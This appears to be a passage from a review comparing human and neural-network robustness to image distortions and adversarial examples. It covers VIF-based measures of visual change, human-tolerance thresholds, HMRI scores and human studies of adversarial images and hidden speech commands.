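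Nobody seems to have published a LAION-C score for a 2026 model. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and five other models on 55 vision benchmarks, but not on LAION-C. GPT-6 Astra scored 77.0% on visual recognition, compared with 98.9% for humans. Rasheed and colleagues took the human figures from the benchmarks' own publications. The gap partly reflects their choice of benchmarks, because they favoured ones on which current models still had room to improve. The damaged photographs in their collection test whether a model can repair a picture, not whether it can recognise what the picture shows.

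*Semantic Apertures* (Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou, 2026) offers a closer substitute. Its pictures show a fogged mirror with the main lines of an object wiped clear, so that an unrelated scene shows through. People and models had to pick the wiped object from ten options. On 498 pictures, people were right 69.9% of the time, and two current models fell on either side of them, gemini-3.8-flash at 79.3% and gpt-6-luna at 51.6%. Seven vision networks scored between 3.8% and 30.2% on almost the same pictures. The human score comes from 51 survey responses, with about five answers per picture, and Vadaei and colleagues could not verify that the responses came from 51 different people.

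Other recent studies have even smaller human groups. *GestaltBench* (2026), which tests whether models can combine local cues into a whole object, has a human reference group of seven. *DistortBench* (2026) has three annotators, all with imaging experience, who were asked to name the distortion rather than the object.

Two larger tests of ordinary distortions mainly compare each model with its own performance on clean pictures. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied 19 distortions to 849 questions, selected from a pool of 4,000 partly because three small models changed their answers as the distortion grew stronger. This selection makes the questions good for revealing instability in models, but it doesn't indicate how well people would answer them.

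In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 models with 49 kinds of alteration and found that how severe a distortion looks poorly predicts how much it harms a model's performance. A strong change in brightness lowered the models' scores on a set of general picture questions by an average of 1.6 points, while a mild "glass blur", which displaces pixels slightly, lowered them by 8.1. Enlarging or warping the picture lowered some models' scores by more than 30 points.

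Saxena and colleagues set the severity levels themselves rather than deriving them from human accuracy, so a "mild" glass blur might be harder for people as well. Xu and colleagues grade a distortion by how far it lowers people's accuracy. That scale could show whether the models are failing on pictures that people find easy, but it would require human trials with the same pictures and questions.

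## Measuring how much distortion people tolerate

Two studies led from the University of Toronto graded distortions on a scale of visual change computed from the images, rather than by people's accuracy. They then ran human trials to find how far along that scale people still recognise things. Their results are less favourable to networks than those of the 2021 laboratory study, partly because the Toronto studies chose and weighted the distortion levels differently.

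### Why a setting is a poor scale

Distortion software usually takes a setting, such as "brightness +50", which adds 50 to every pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255. In a dark photograph with values between 10 and 60, this keeps every difference between pixels and probably makes the picture easier to see. In a bright photograph, values of 210 and 250 both become 255, the maximum, so any edge between them disappears. A graph of accuracy against the brightness setting therefore combines results for pictures that the setting improved and pictures that it damaged.

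Numbered severity levels have the same problem. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) compared two programs that offer "Gaussian blur" at levels 1 to 5, one from ImageNet-C and one from research on picture quality. The levels did not match, either by eye or by measurement. Even within ImageNet-C, the levels were unevenly spaced in their measured distance from the original picture.

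### Visual change

The Toronto studies define visual change, written Δv, as

Δv = max(0, 1 − VIF)

Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), a measure from Sheikh and Bovik's *Image Information and Visual Quality*, estimates how much information about the original picture a viewer's brain could extract from the distorted version, as a share of what it could extract from the original. A perfect copy has a VIF of 1 and a Δv of 0. If nothing of the original survives, VIF is 0 and Δv is 1.

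To calculate VIF, a program splits both pictures into bands of finer and coarser detail and compares them patch by patch. It assumes that the eye and brain add a little random noise of their own. In simplified form, the information from one patch, in bits, is

- ½ log₂(1 + S/N) for the original
- ½ log₂(1 + g²S/(N + D)) for the distorted picture

where S is the strength of the detail in the patch, N is the viewer's own noise, g is the factor by which the distortion weakens the detail, and D is the noise that the distortion adds. VIF is the total for the distorted picture divided by the total for the original.

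Suppose S is 15 and N is 1, so the original patch carries 2 bits. Adding noise with D = 4 reduces this to ½ log₂(1 + 15/5), or 1 bit. A blur that cuts g² to one fifth also leaves 1 bit. Both distortions have a VIF of 0.5 and a Δv of 0.5, although their settings share no unit.

Sheikh and Bovik give scores for three altered versions of one photograph, all with about the same average squared pixel error. The version with stronger contrast had a VIF of 1.10, the blurred one 0.07 and the heavily compressed one 0.10. VIF can exceed 1 because stronger contrast can make a picture clearer than the original. Δv counts any such improvement as no change, so it is 0 for the version with stronger contrast, 0.93 for the blurred one and 0.90 for the compressed one.

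VIF predicts people's opinions of picture quality well. For 779 distorted pictures, each rated by about 20 to 25 people, its correlation with the ratings was 0.95, compared with 0.83 for a standard measure of pixel error. But the raters judged how visible and annoying the damage was, and a car can still be easy to recognize in a picture that looks bad. Becker and colleagues treat measures of this kind as descriptions of how strong a distortion is, not as predictions of how hard it makes a task.

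The formula also assumes that, within each small area, a distortion acts like a mixture of blur and noise. That fits many distortions, but Sheikh and Bovik acknowledge that it fits poorly for heavy JPEG compression, which breaks a picture into visible blocks. Their version uses only brightness, so it would miss a change of hue at constant brightness. Because it compares patches at the same position, it can't handle rotation, enlargement or warping. A picture shifted by a few pixels would score badly, although people would hardly notice the shift. The scale therefore leaves out enlargement and warping, which badly hurt the performance of some models tested by Saxena and colleagues.

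Newer measures use neural networks to compare pictures and may cover more kinds of change. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, the later of the Toronto studies, keeps VIF because the kinds of change a learned measure covers can depend unpredictably on its training data. *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations* (2024) warns that a measure tuned only to predict how visible distortions are can neglect other features of human vision, such as tolerance of small geometric changes.

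### Requirements based on what people tolerate

Hu, Salay and colleagues wrote *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) to give engineers a requirement they could check automatically before putting a vision system into a car. Existing robustness checks mostly covered changes too small for people to notice. The paper's rule is that a change to a picture that does not affect people's decisions should not affect the system's either. Several of the same researchers had already proposed the idea in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (2020).

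The rule becomes two requirements, each with its own limit on visual change:

- **Correctness-preservation:** on distorted pictures with Δv up to a limit t_c, the system must be right at least as often as on the originals.
- **Prediction-preservation:** on distorted pictures with Δv up to a limit t_p, the system must repeat its answer to the original at least as often as it does when the picture has barely changed.

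Checking prediction-preservation requires no correct labels, so engineers can do it on unlabelled camera footage. The human-tolerated range runs from 0 to t_c or t_p, and human trials determine that upper limit.

In one small illustration, ResNet-50 correctly classified one of three original photographs and two of six brightened versions, so it met the correctness requirement with 33% on both. But it failed the prediction requirement because it repeated its original answer on only five of the six brightened versions, compared with all three of the least changed versions. The illustration also shows a gap in the correctness requirement. A network that is usually wrong can meet it by staying equally wrong, because people determine only how much distortion the network must withstand, not how accurate it must be.

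To choose distortions, Hu and colleagues began with a published checklist of hazards in computer vision and two software libraries that together offer 50 distortions. They matched 45 of these to a hazard on the list, and 31 of those could vary continuously. They kept one per hazard, which left eight.

About 2,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, then judged whether photographs showed a car. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask. For each distortion there were 1,000 pairs of an original and a distorted version, and five people judged every picture, which gave 80,000 answers in all. People saw the originals just as briefly, so their accuracy on distorted pictures was compared with their accuracy on originals seen at a glance, rather than with perfect accuracy.

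### How the threshold is set

The researchers sorted the picture pairs by Δv, divided the scale into equal intervals and smoothed the results. For each interval they then ran a one-sided binomial test, which gives the probability of at least that many wrong answers if people were still as accurate as on the originals. The limit t_c is where the drop in accuracy becomes significant at the 5% level. They found t_p in the same way from the consistency of people's answers.

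| Distortion | Limit for correctness (t_c) | Limit for prediction (t_p) |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Colour-channel shift | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

For images distorted with frost, people's accuracy did not measurably fall until the image had lost about 84% of its information, as measured by visual information fidelity (VIF). They kept giving the same answers until the loss reached 91%.

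The order of the distortions is limited evidence about human vision, and limits of 0.98 for blur and 0.84 for frost don't show that people cope better with blur. When Sheikh and Bovik tested VIF, they used only the finest band of detail, which blur removes first. People can recognise a car from its coarse shape, so a measure that depends on fine detail would give blur a very high Δv long before people had trouble. The curves relating VIF to people's ratings also diverged between distortions when quality was poor, and most of the limits in the table are close to the top of the scale.

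The limits also depend on the pictures. On CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs that already look blurry, the correctness limit was 0.61 for frost and 0.60 for JPEG compression. To check that the limits would hold for new ImageNet photographs, the researchers recalculated the human curves from two random subsets, each with 60% of the pictures, and found no significant difference from the full results. This check is weak because the full results include both subsets.

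The two limits for contrast are hard to reconcile. With only two possible answers, people's accuracy can stay level while their answers change only if about as many wrong answers become right as right ones become wrong. Chance may explain part of the difference, and so may how the researchers measured consistency. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph, so the human measure compares one person's answer to the original with another person's answer to the distorted version, whereas the network measure compares the same network's answers to both.

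### The ResNet-50 check

To check a network, the researchers drew 200 batches of 50 photographs, distorted each by a random amount within the human-tolerated range, and compared the network's scores before and after. ResNet-50's accuracy at telling cars from other objects fell from 99.53% to 99.08% under Gaussian noise, a drop of 0.45 points with a standard deviation of 0.61. A network passed only if its drop plus 1.645 standard deviations was no more than zero. For ResNet-50 the sum was about 1.45 points, so it failed. None of the 13 networks met any of the requirements with 95% confidence.

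A network can fail this check even if noise did not clearly harm it. People count as tolerant unless the data show a drop in score, whereas a network passes only if the data rule out a drop. ResNet-50 would have passed by the standard applied to people, because its drop was smaller than one standard deviation. With a margin of error that large, a network would have to score a full point higher on noisy pictures than on clean ones to pass, and ResNet-50 had less than half a point left to gain.

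The size of the accuracy drop is more informative than the verdict. Most drops were half a point or less on ImageNet photographs but larger on CIFAR-10. One network trained to resist small adversarial changes lost 8 points under contrast changes and 4.8 under JPEG compression. It ranked first of seven for JPEG compression on CIFAR-10-C, the small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C, but fifth by accuracy lost across the range of distortion people tolerate. Hu and colleagues attribute such differences in ranking to the benchmark's emphasis on mild distortions.

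### Tolerance or too few answers

A test that finds no significant drop may have too few answers to detect one. If people are right on 95% of the original pictures, measured accuracy in an interval with 25 answers would have to fall to 84% before the drop was significant under a binomial test. With 100 answers it would have to fall to 90%, and with 1,000 to about 94%. If people's true accuracy had fallen to 90%, a test with 100 answers would miss the drop about 45% of the time.

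People gave about 5,000 answers to distorted pictures for each type of distortion, an average of 100 for each of the 50 intervals. Levels that few pictures reached would have fewer. With so few answers per interval, the human-tolerated range probably includes some distortion that slightly harms people's recognition. The later Toronto study supports this, because people's accuracy declined slowly even at low levels of visual change, then fell quickly after a turning point.

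The test can also set the limit too low. If 20 intervals had no real drop and the tests were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one showed a significant drop by luck. Smoothing reduces this risk. The test also overstates the strength of the evidence, because a confusing photograph can mislead all five people who see it, so their answers are not independent.

Offering only two answers also hides some of the harm. If people lose sight of the object in 10% of pictures and guess, their accuracy falls by 5 points with two options and by 9.4 with sixteen. In the later study, which used sixteen options, people's accuracy under uniform noise began to fall at a Δv of about 0.8, while the limit for Gaussian noise in the car task was 0.91. The two kinds of noise affected people about equally, so much of the difference may be due to the car task being easier.

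An overly wide range makes a safety requirement stricter, because the network has to withstand more distortion. But having less data should not make it easier to claim that people tolerate a given amount of distortion. An experimenter could decide in advance how large a drop is harmless, say two points, and extend the range only as far as the data rule out a larger drop. A small study would then produce a narrow range. Applying the same margin to networks would also make the burden of proof the same for both.

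### Accuracy over the whole range

*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the single threshold with a curve of accuracy at every level of visual change. The study used 14 distortions, including four kinds of noise and six kinds of blur. The 7,718 crowd workers who passed the qualification tests and attention checks saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then chose among sixteen categories. They gave about 70,000 answers to distorted pictures and 50,000 to originals, or roughly 16 per person.

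To measure an observer's robustness, the researchers:

1. distort many pictures with randomly chosen settings and calculate Δv for each;
2. sort the pictures into 40 equal intervals of Δv and find the share of correct answers in each;
3. fit a smooth curve s(v) that can never rise as v, the visual change, increases;
4. take the area under the curve from 0 to 1.

The area under the accuracy curve is the average accuracy if every level of visual change is equally common. Using more pictures at one level makes the estimate of the curve more precise there, but doesn't give that level more weight in the average. Unlike a psychometric function, the curve has no fixed S shape.

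An ordinary benchmark weights each level of distortion by the number of pictures that happen to fall there. To measure coverage, Shen and colleagues counted how many of the 40 intervals on the distortion scale (Δv) contained at least 20 pictures. ImageNet-C covered 56% of the scale for Gaussian blur, 44% for Gaussian noise and 33% for motion blur, compared with 97%, 87% and 97% for their own test. For Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C had almost no pictures with a Δv below 0.5. One version of ResNet-50 scored higher than another on ImageNet-C's noisy pictures but lower on average over the whole scale.

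The choice of levels has reversed rankings elsewhere too. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 classifiers on generated pictures in which conditions change gradually. They found that the ranking could depend on both the kind of change and its strength.

### Two indices

From the human curve and a network's curve, Shen and colleagues calculate two numbers. The Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) shows how much of human performance the network matches. The Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI) shows how much of the network's own performance lies above the human curve:

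HMRI = 1 − (area where people lead) / (area under the human curve)

MRSI = (area where the network leads) / (area under the network's curve)

An invented example with flat steps instead of smooth curves shows how they work:

| Visual change | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.6 | 95% | 90% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 30% | 40% |

The area under the human curve is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.30, or 0.79, and the area under the network's is 0.74. People lead by 5 points over 0.6 of the scale and by 20 points over another 0.2, for a total area of 0.07. The network leads by 10 points over the last 0.2, an area of 0.02. HMRI is therefore 1 − 0.07/0.79, or 0.91, and MRSI is 0.02/0.74, or 0.03.

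A network gets an HMRI of 1 only if it equals or beats people at every level, because a lead at one level can't make up for a deficit at another. If the network in the example scored 70% on the strongest distortions, its average would rise to 80%, above the human 79%, but its HMRI would still be 0.91.

Under Gaussian noise, none of the 21 networks reached an HMRI of 1 for accuracy. The three closest were the vision transformers DINOv2 and DeiT-B and an adversarially trained ConvNeXt. All three beat people once Δv exceeded 0.85. People's largest remaining lead was on blur.

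The same three networks reached an HMRI of 1 for consistency under Gaussian noise, but the comparison favours networks. As in the car experiment, nobody saw the same photograph twice, so human consistency was again measured between different people. If two people are each right on 95% of the originals but make mistakes on different pictures, they can disagree on nearly 10% of unaltered pictures. A standard network always gives the same answer for the same unaltered picture, which helps explain why every network was more consistent than people at low levels of noise.

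Shen and colleagues also retrained networks briefly on about 12,000 pictures with the same distortions as in the test. These are the results for a standard ResNet-50, with the human averages worked out from its published scores:

| Distortion | People, average accuracy | ResNet-50 before | ResNet-50 after | HMRI before | HMRI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median blur | 84% | 53% | 69% | 0.64 | 0.83 |
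| Frost | 81% | 43% | 58% | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Glass blur | 82% | 47% | 65% | 0.57 | 0.77 |

A little practice closed between a third and just over half of the gap in average accuracy. HMRI does not correct for what a network was trained on.

People's curves for the four kinds of noise did not differ significantly, and neither did those for five of the six kinds of blur. The researchers suggest reusing human results within each group to reduce the number of crowd trials, although the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the curves are the same. Networks performed better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise at high levels. Human results for one kind of noise may therefore apply to another, but each network still needs testing on both.

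### Why people led by more than in 2021

Shen and colleagues conclude that the gap between people and networks is larger than the 2021 laboratory study found. The two studies differ in so many ways that the larger gap can't be attributed to any one difference.

Much of it probably comes from using different standards for matching people. In 2021, a network beat people on a dataset if its average accuracy was higher than theirs. To get an HMRI of 1, a network's accuracy must never fall below the human curve. The network that averages 80% in the example above would have counted as better than people by the 2021 standard, but as worse than people by the 2024 one.

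The comparison also depends on how the distortion levels are weighted. In 2021, the researchers gave equal weight to each strength they included, wherever it lay on the scale of visual change. If every part of that scale counts equally instead, about 80% of the score for uniform noise comes from levels where people are still close to their best, and at most a fifth comes from levels where strong networks overtake them. In the example, the original network would lead people by 44% to 40% on a benchmark with one level at 0.7 and four above 0.8, although people lead by 79% to 74% over the whole scale.

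Restoring the hardest levels, which the 2021 averages left out, should help networks, because they tend to lead there. The wider range also restores a long stretch of the easiest levels, where a network can at best roughly tie with people.

The mix of distortions more clearly favors people. Six of the 14 distortions were kinds of blur, compared with one of the 17 datasets in 2021, and people had stayed well ahead on blur in 2021 too. The studies found that strong networks can beat people at some levels of noise, and they differ mainly in how much weight they give those levels.

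Using crowd workers probably made the human lead smaller. They worked on their own screens and answered only about 16 questions each, unlike the students in the 2021 laboratory study. Their results give a better estimate of how the average person performs, but they probably did worse than practised students would have, unless the checks screened out many weaker workers.

The networks also differed. At least eight of the 21 were versions of ResNet-50, and Shen and colleagues do not list Noisy Student or ViT-L, the two models that beat the human average in 2021. This selection could make networks look worse as a group, but it does less to explain why the best ones fell short, because DINOv2 then led the ImageNet-C ranking.

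Someone could separate some of these causes by calculating Δv for the 2021 pictures and rescoring the stored answers with equal weight along the scale. Equal weight is itself a choice, and Shen and colleagues note that a network for the Arctic might need more weight on heavy snow. For a car, it would be natural to weight each condition by how often it occurs on the road.

### Newer tasks and models

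*Reliability Requirements*, a follow-up to the car experiment, extends the threshold method to object detection, in which a system must find objects as well as name them. A single accuracy figure is not enough, because a system can find more objects but raise more false alarms in doing so. The researchers therefore apply the binomial test at each point of the curve describing this trade-off.

Nobody seems to have published HMRI or MRSI scores for a newer model, including the general-purpose ones that take both pictures and text. The closest work is *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025), which measured the weakest distortion that such models can detect and compared it with human results. People noticed blur at an average level of 1.24 on a scale that runs to 50, and noise at 2.24, but they may still recognise objects at much higher levels. A model's ability to detect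 faint blur likewise doesn't show whether it can name blurred objects.

Identifying the kind of distortion is another separate ability. The three annotators for *DistortBench* recognised Gaussian blur every time but white noise only 37.5% of the time. They recognised the smearing left by noise removal 83% of the time, compared with an average of 26% for the models. To find out how much distortion a current model tolerates, someone would have to show it the Toronto pictures and ask what they contain. The pictures, human answers and scoring code are public, so this would need no new human trials.

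## Adversarial images and sounds shown to people

An adversarial example is an input that an optimisation procedure has altered so that one particular model gets it wrong, whereas blur and noise are not tailored to any viewer. Researchers show adversarial images and sounds to people to find out whether they make the same mistake as the model. People seldom do, but this is weaker evidence of human robustness than it seems, because the alterations were optimised against the model and not against people.

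### An attack on one observer

A computer makes an adversarial image by changing the pixels slightly, checking how the model's answer shifts, and keeping the changes that push the model towards a wrong answer. It repeats this many times. A limit, usually written ε, keeps the result close to the original. If ε is 8, no pixel can change by more than 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The procedure needs the model's outputs and often its internal workings too. Nobody has that kind of access to a human brain, so the adversarial images shown to people are designed to fool models.

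Showing a person and a model the same adversarial image is an unequal comparison if the image was made to fool that model. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) instead compares people with a "surrogate", a second network with the same design as the attacked one but trained separately. Both the people and the surrogate see images made to fool the first network.

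In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point to two possible explanations for a good human score: people with time to look may be more robust than networks, or they may be highly vulnerable to changes that an attack on a network does not produce. Testing people on attacks made for networks can therefore reveal a human weakness but can't rule one out.

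### Guessing the network's label

Some adversarial images are abstract patterns or coloured static that a network confidently labels "bagel" or "armadillo". In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people could identify the network's label. They told 200 online participants that a machine had named each of 48 patterns and asked them to guess its answer from two labels, the network's and one chosen at random from the labels of the other patterns. Participants picked the network's label 74% of the time.

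Seven more experiments covered static, altered handwritten digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and 3D objects with misleading textures. In each, between 81% and 91% of people matched the network more often than chance would predict.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that Zhou and Firestone's agreement figures give the share of people who matched the network more often than chance, not the share of answers that matched. Two of the experiments showed all 48 labels with every pattern. Someone choosing at random would match the network on one of the 48 patterns on average, so two matches counted as above chance. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one match. If everyone guessed at random, 26.4% would get two or more matches and 37.2% would get exactly one, so this method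 would report 45% agreement with the network (26.4 + 18.6).

The real participants reached 88% and 90%, so they were not guessing at random. But they matched the network on only 10% of the patterns, and none of the 335 people matched it on half or more.

Dujmović and colleagues then varied the wrong answers. When the wrong answers were three random labels, people chose the network's label half the time across ten patterns. In another version, the researchers picked wrong answers that shared some visual feature with the pattern, and agreement fell almost to chance. For a bright orange curve that the network had labelled "volcano", for example, the wrong answers included "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

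| Labels offered for the abstract patterns | Agreement with the network | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| The network's label and a random one | 74% | 50% |
| The network's first and second choices | 62% | 50% |
| All 48 labels, guessing the machine's answer | 10% | 2% |
| All 48 labels, answering "What is this?" | 10% | 2% |
| The network's label and three random ones | 50% | 25% |
| The network's label and three that share a visual feature | 28.5% | 25% |

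In the test in the last row, people would presumably choose the right label easily for a photograph of a real volcano. The patterns evidently resemble the objects in their labels without showing them. However, the researchers chose the competing labels by eye, which made the test behind the 28.5% figure deliberately hard, while the test behind the 74% figure was easy.

The choice of patterns affects how often people agree with the network as much as the choice of labels does. Dujmović and colleagues showed people five patterns from each of ten categories, all given the same label by the network, and asked which fit the label best and which fit it worst. A new group agreed with the network well above chance on the best-fitting patterns and below chance on the worst-fitting ones, although the network was equally confident about both. For images that look like static, Zhou and Firestone had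 found 29% agreement, compared with 12.5% expected by chance, but their eight images often had a faint object near the centre. Dujmović and colleagues generated new static images, and people matched none of them to the network's label significantly more often than chance.

The two teams disagree more about what the results imply than about what people see. Zhou and Firestone doubt that their participants recognised objects in most of the images. They distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing: a cloud can look like a dog without looking to be one. A standard classifier has to pick one of its labels even if a picture shows nothing, and the experiments required people to do the same.

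Making people choose a label is a reasonable way to test whether a network responds to features that people can also see, and the results suggest that it sometimes does. But a robustness baseline has to establish whether a person would mistake an adversarial pattern for an object such as a bagel. That requires letting people answer "nothing", which none of these experiments did.

### Commands hidden in noise

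Lepori and Firestone based their synthetic speech on an earlier attack, in which researchers stripped spoken commands of the features a speech-recognition program did not use. The program still recognised the commands, but no listener could transcribe them, so the researchers concluded that people did not hear them as speech.

Lepori and Firestone offered listeners two possible answers instead of asking for a transcription. They ran five experiments with 100 recruits each, and on average about 77% passed the checks on attention and sound quality. The last column of this table is a rough estimate of how often listeners knew the answer.

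| Task | Correct | Known, if listeners guessed the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Say which of two clips is speech and which is speech played backwards | 70.6% | 41% |
| Say whether a single clip is speech | 62.2% | 24% |
| Choose the next word of a familiar phrase | 67.6% | 35% |
| Choose the answer to a spoken sum | 64.6% | 29% |

The estimate assumes that listeners either know the answer or guess between the two options. If they know it on a fraction k of trials, their score is k + (1 − k)/2, so for a score of 70.6%, k is about 41%. The listeners clearly heard something in the clips, but by this estimate they guessed on most trials.

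The arithmetic problems are the best evidence that some listeners understood whole messages, because mishearing one word in "six minus two" changes the answer. Listeners scored 67.8% on the problems where a strategy like choosing the smaller number after hearing only "minus" gives the wrong answer, though such a strategy could do fairly well overall. The phrases are weaker evidence, since anyone who hears "crying" can choose "milk" over "medicine", and Lepori and Firestone used only the 20 phrases that listeners had identified best in an earlier experiment.

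Lepori and Firestone argue that transcription is too strict a test because people do not explicitly report much of what they perceive. Transcription is also stricter than security requires, since a phone's owner only has to notice that someone is playing it a command. But Lepori and Firestone's listeners knew that the clips contained hidden messages, whereas a phone's owner would have no warning and might ignore noise that an alert listener would recognise as speech. Researchers could test for this by playing the clips to people who are busy with something else and then asking what they noticed.

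### Small changes seen for a moment

The other main kind of adversarial image is a photograph with a change small enough that people still see the same object. Elsayed and colleagues tested whether such changes affect people. They designed each change to fool ten networks, because a change that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. They also added a filter that imitates how human vision blurs away from the centre of gaze.

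Thirty-eight people saw photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of masks, and pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The changes were large enough for people to see on the screen, with a limit, ε, of 32 for the first two kinds of altered picture below and 40 for the third. There were four kinds of picture:

- the original photograph;
- the photograph altered towards the other answer, such as a cat altered towards "dog";
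- the photograph with the same alteration added upside down;
- a photograph of something else, such as an aeroplane, altered towards one of the two answers.

The upside-down alteration disturbs the picture by the same amount but has almost no effect on networks. It changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers from two networks that the researchers had not used to design the alterations. Because both buttons are wrong for the aeroplane, it shows whether an alteration steers people towards a particular answer or merely makes the picture harder to see.

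People made more errors when the alteration was the right way up than when it was upside down. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appears to be the same experiment, with the same number of people in each part, and puts the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. When both answers offered were wrong, people also chose the one the alteration favoured more than half of the time. The alterations therefore did more than degrade the picture, but they affected networks far more than people. Attacks on the two networks not used to design the alterations succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time.

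The effect did not appear in every comparison either. Each person was tested on up to three pairs of animals or vegetables, which gave 91 comparisons in all. In 61 of them, the person was less accurate when the alteration was the right way up than when it was upside down.

Elsayed and colleagues used short exposures so that people would make enough mistakes to reveal a small effect. They believed the alterations would not generally fool people who had unlimited time. Veerabadran and colleagues later tested this on 50 people, using the cat and dog pictures. With no time limit, people got 13.5% of the altered pictures wrong, compared with 8.9% of the controls. The researchers suggest that a change this large may simply cover important parts of the animal.

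### Why a small bias is not the same as being fooled

Veerabadran and colleagues therefore tried much smaller changes, with ε between 2 and 16, and again let people look for as long as they liked. In the most informative of these experiments, 389 people saw two copies of one photograph, for example of an omelette. One copy was altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks people chose the copy that looked more like a cat, and in others the one that looked more like a truck. Both copies showed the same omelette, so the object itself could not help people choose.

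Averaged over the four sizes of change, people chose the copy that the change favoured 55 to 57% of the time. Even the smallest change, 2 steps out of 255, produced a detectable bias, with people choosing the favoured copy on 52% of trials. The figure was 85.3% for a network that was not used to make the images.

A bias of two points is hard to detect. The standard error of a percentage near 50% is about 50/√n points, where n is the number of choices, so it takes 2,500 choices to reduce it to one point. By the same reasoning as for the speech clips, a score of 52% would mean that the alteration determined about 4% of choices and people guessed the rest. The equivalent figure for the network is about 71%.

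This experiment made people compare two pictures that both lacked a cat, so they couldn't use the information they would normally rely on. Nobody mistook an omelette for a cat. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed participants single altered images and asked them to name the object, the participants made relatively few errors, even with an ε of 16. Networks fail at this naming task, so it is the one that belongs in a human baseline for robustness.

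The bias is still informative about how people and networks resemble each other. In the omelette experiment, people chose differently between the same two images depending on whether the question was about cats or trucks, so they were not just picking the sharper copy. Also, when asked to choose between alterations made with a vision transformer and with a convolutional network, people chose the transformer's about 60 to 63% of the time. The transformer's alterations tended to follow the edges of objects, and people's preference was weakly related to how strongly the alterations followed those edges.

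Veerabadran and colleagues worry that a tiny bias could matter if an altered photograph of a politician reached millions of people, but they did not test whether such a change affects judgements of character or trustworthiness.

### Changes that people do see

People are much easier to mislead with image changes designed against an adversarially trained network than with changes designed against an ordinary one. Gaziv and colleagues took photographs from nine categories, such as dog, frog, bird and crab, and used versions of ResNet-50 to find changes that would alter the network's answer. Online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds without a mask, then chose among the nine categories with no time limit.

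The researchers limited the overall size of the change rather than the change to any single pixel. Their main limit was 30, on a scale where two unrelated ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Spread over the 150,528 colour values in each picture, a change of 30 typically alters each value by 30/√150,528, or 0.077 of the full range. That is about 20 steps out of 255, well above the smallest changes in the omelette experiment.

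Changes of this size, made with an adversarially trained network, caused about 90% of people's answers to differ from the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Changes made with an ordinary ResNet-50 had very little effect on people. Mixing in part of a real photograph of the target category, within the same size limit, didn't work either. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

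A change had to be about twice as strong to disrupt people as much as it disrupted the surrogate network. Comparing people with the surrogate gives a better estimate of the human advantage than comparing them with the network under attack, but it probably still overstates that advantage. The surrogate has the same design and training images as the attacked network, so a change that fools one is likely to fool the other.

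Adversarially trained networks do not necessarily sort pictures as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four such networks and used an image generator to search for pictures that two of them labelled differently, such as one that the first network labelled "lion" and the second "container ship". Sixty people chose between the two labels for these pictures, again with no time limit. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85 to 87% of the time. Each network predicted people's answers only 48.6 to 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to have it disagree with another network.

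The average of about 50% follows from the design, because the two networks gave opposite answers to every picture and any label a person chose matched exactly one of them. The result does show that none of the four agreed with people much more often than the others.

A fairer test uses seventeen other adversarially trained networks that played no part in making the pictures. They matched a person's answer 67.3% of the time on average, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. The test is still somewhat unfair to the networks, because Reznik and colleagues searched for pictures that networks of this kind disagree about but did not search for pictures that people disagree about. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) comes closer to doing so by generating images at the boundaries between a network's categories, on the hypothesis that different people will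 see different things in them.

### When the label no longer fits

Elsayed and colleagues count an answer as a mistake when it differs from the label people gave the original photograph. They assume that the alteration is too small to change what the picture shows. That assumption fails for an invalid adversarial image, which is altered so much that people no longer see the object its label names. If a change stops nearly everyone from seeing a dog, for example, it makes little sense to mark "dog" as the right answer.

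In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) looked for invalid images in a standard test of adversarial robustness. The test uses 10,000 very small photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and lets the attack change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255. Their best network correctly classified 93.68% of the original photographs and 73.71% after the attack, a record in 2024.

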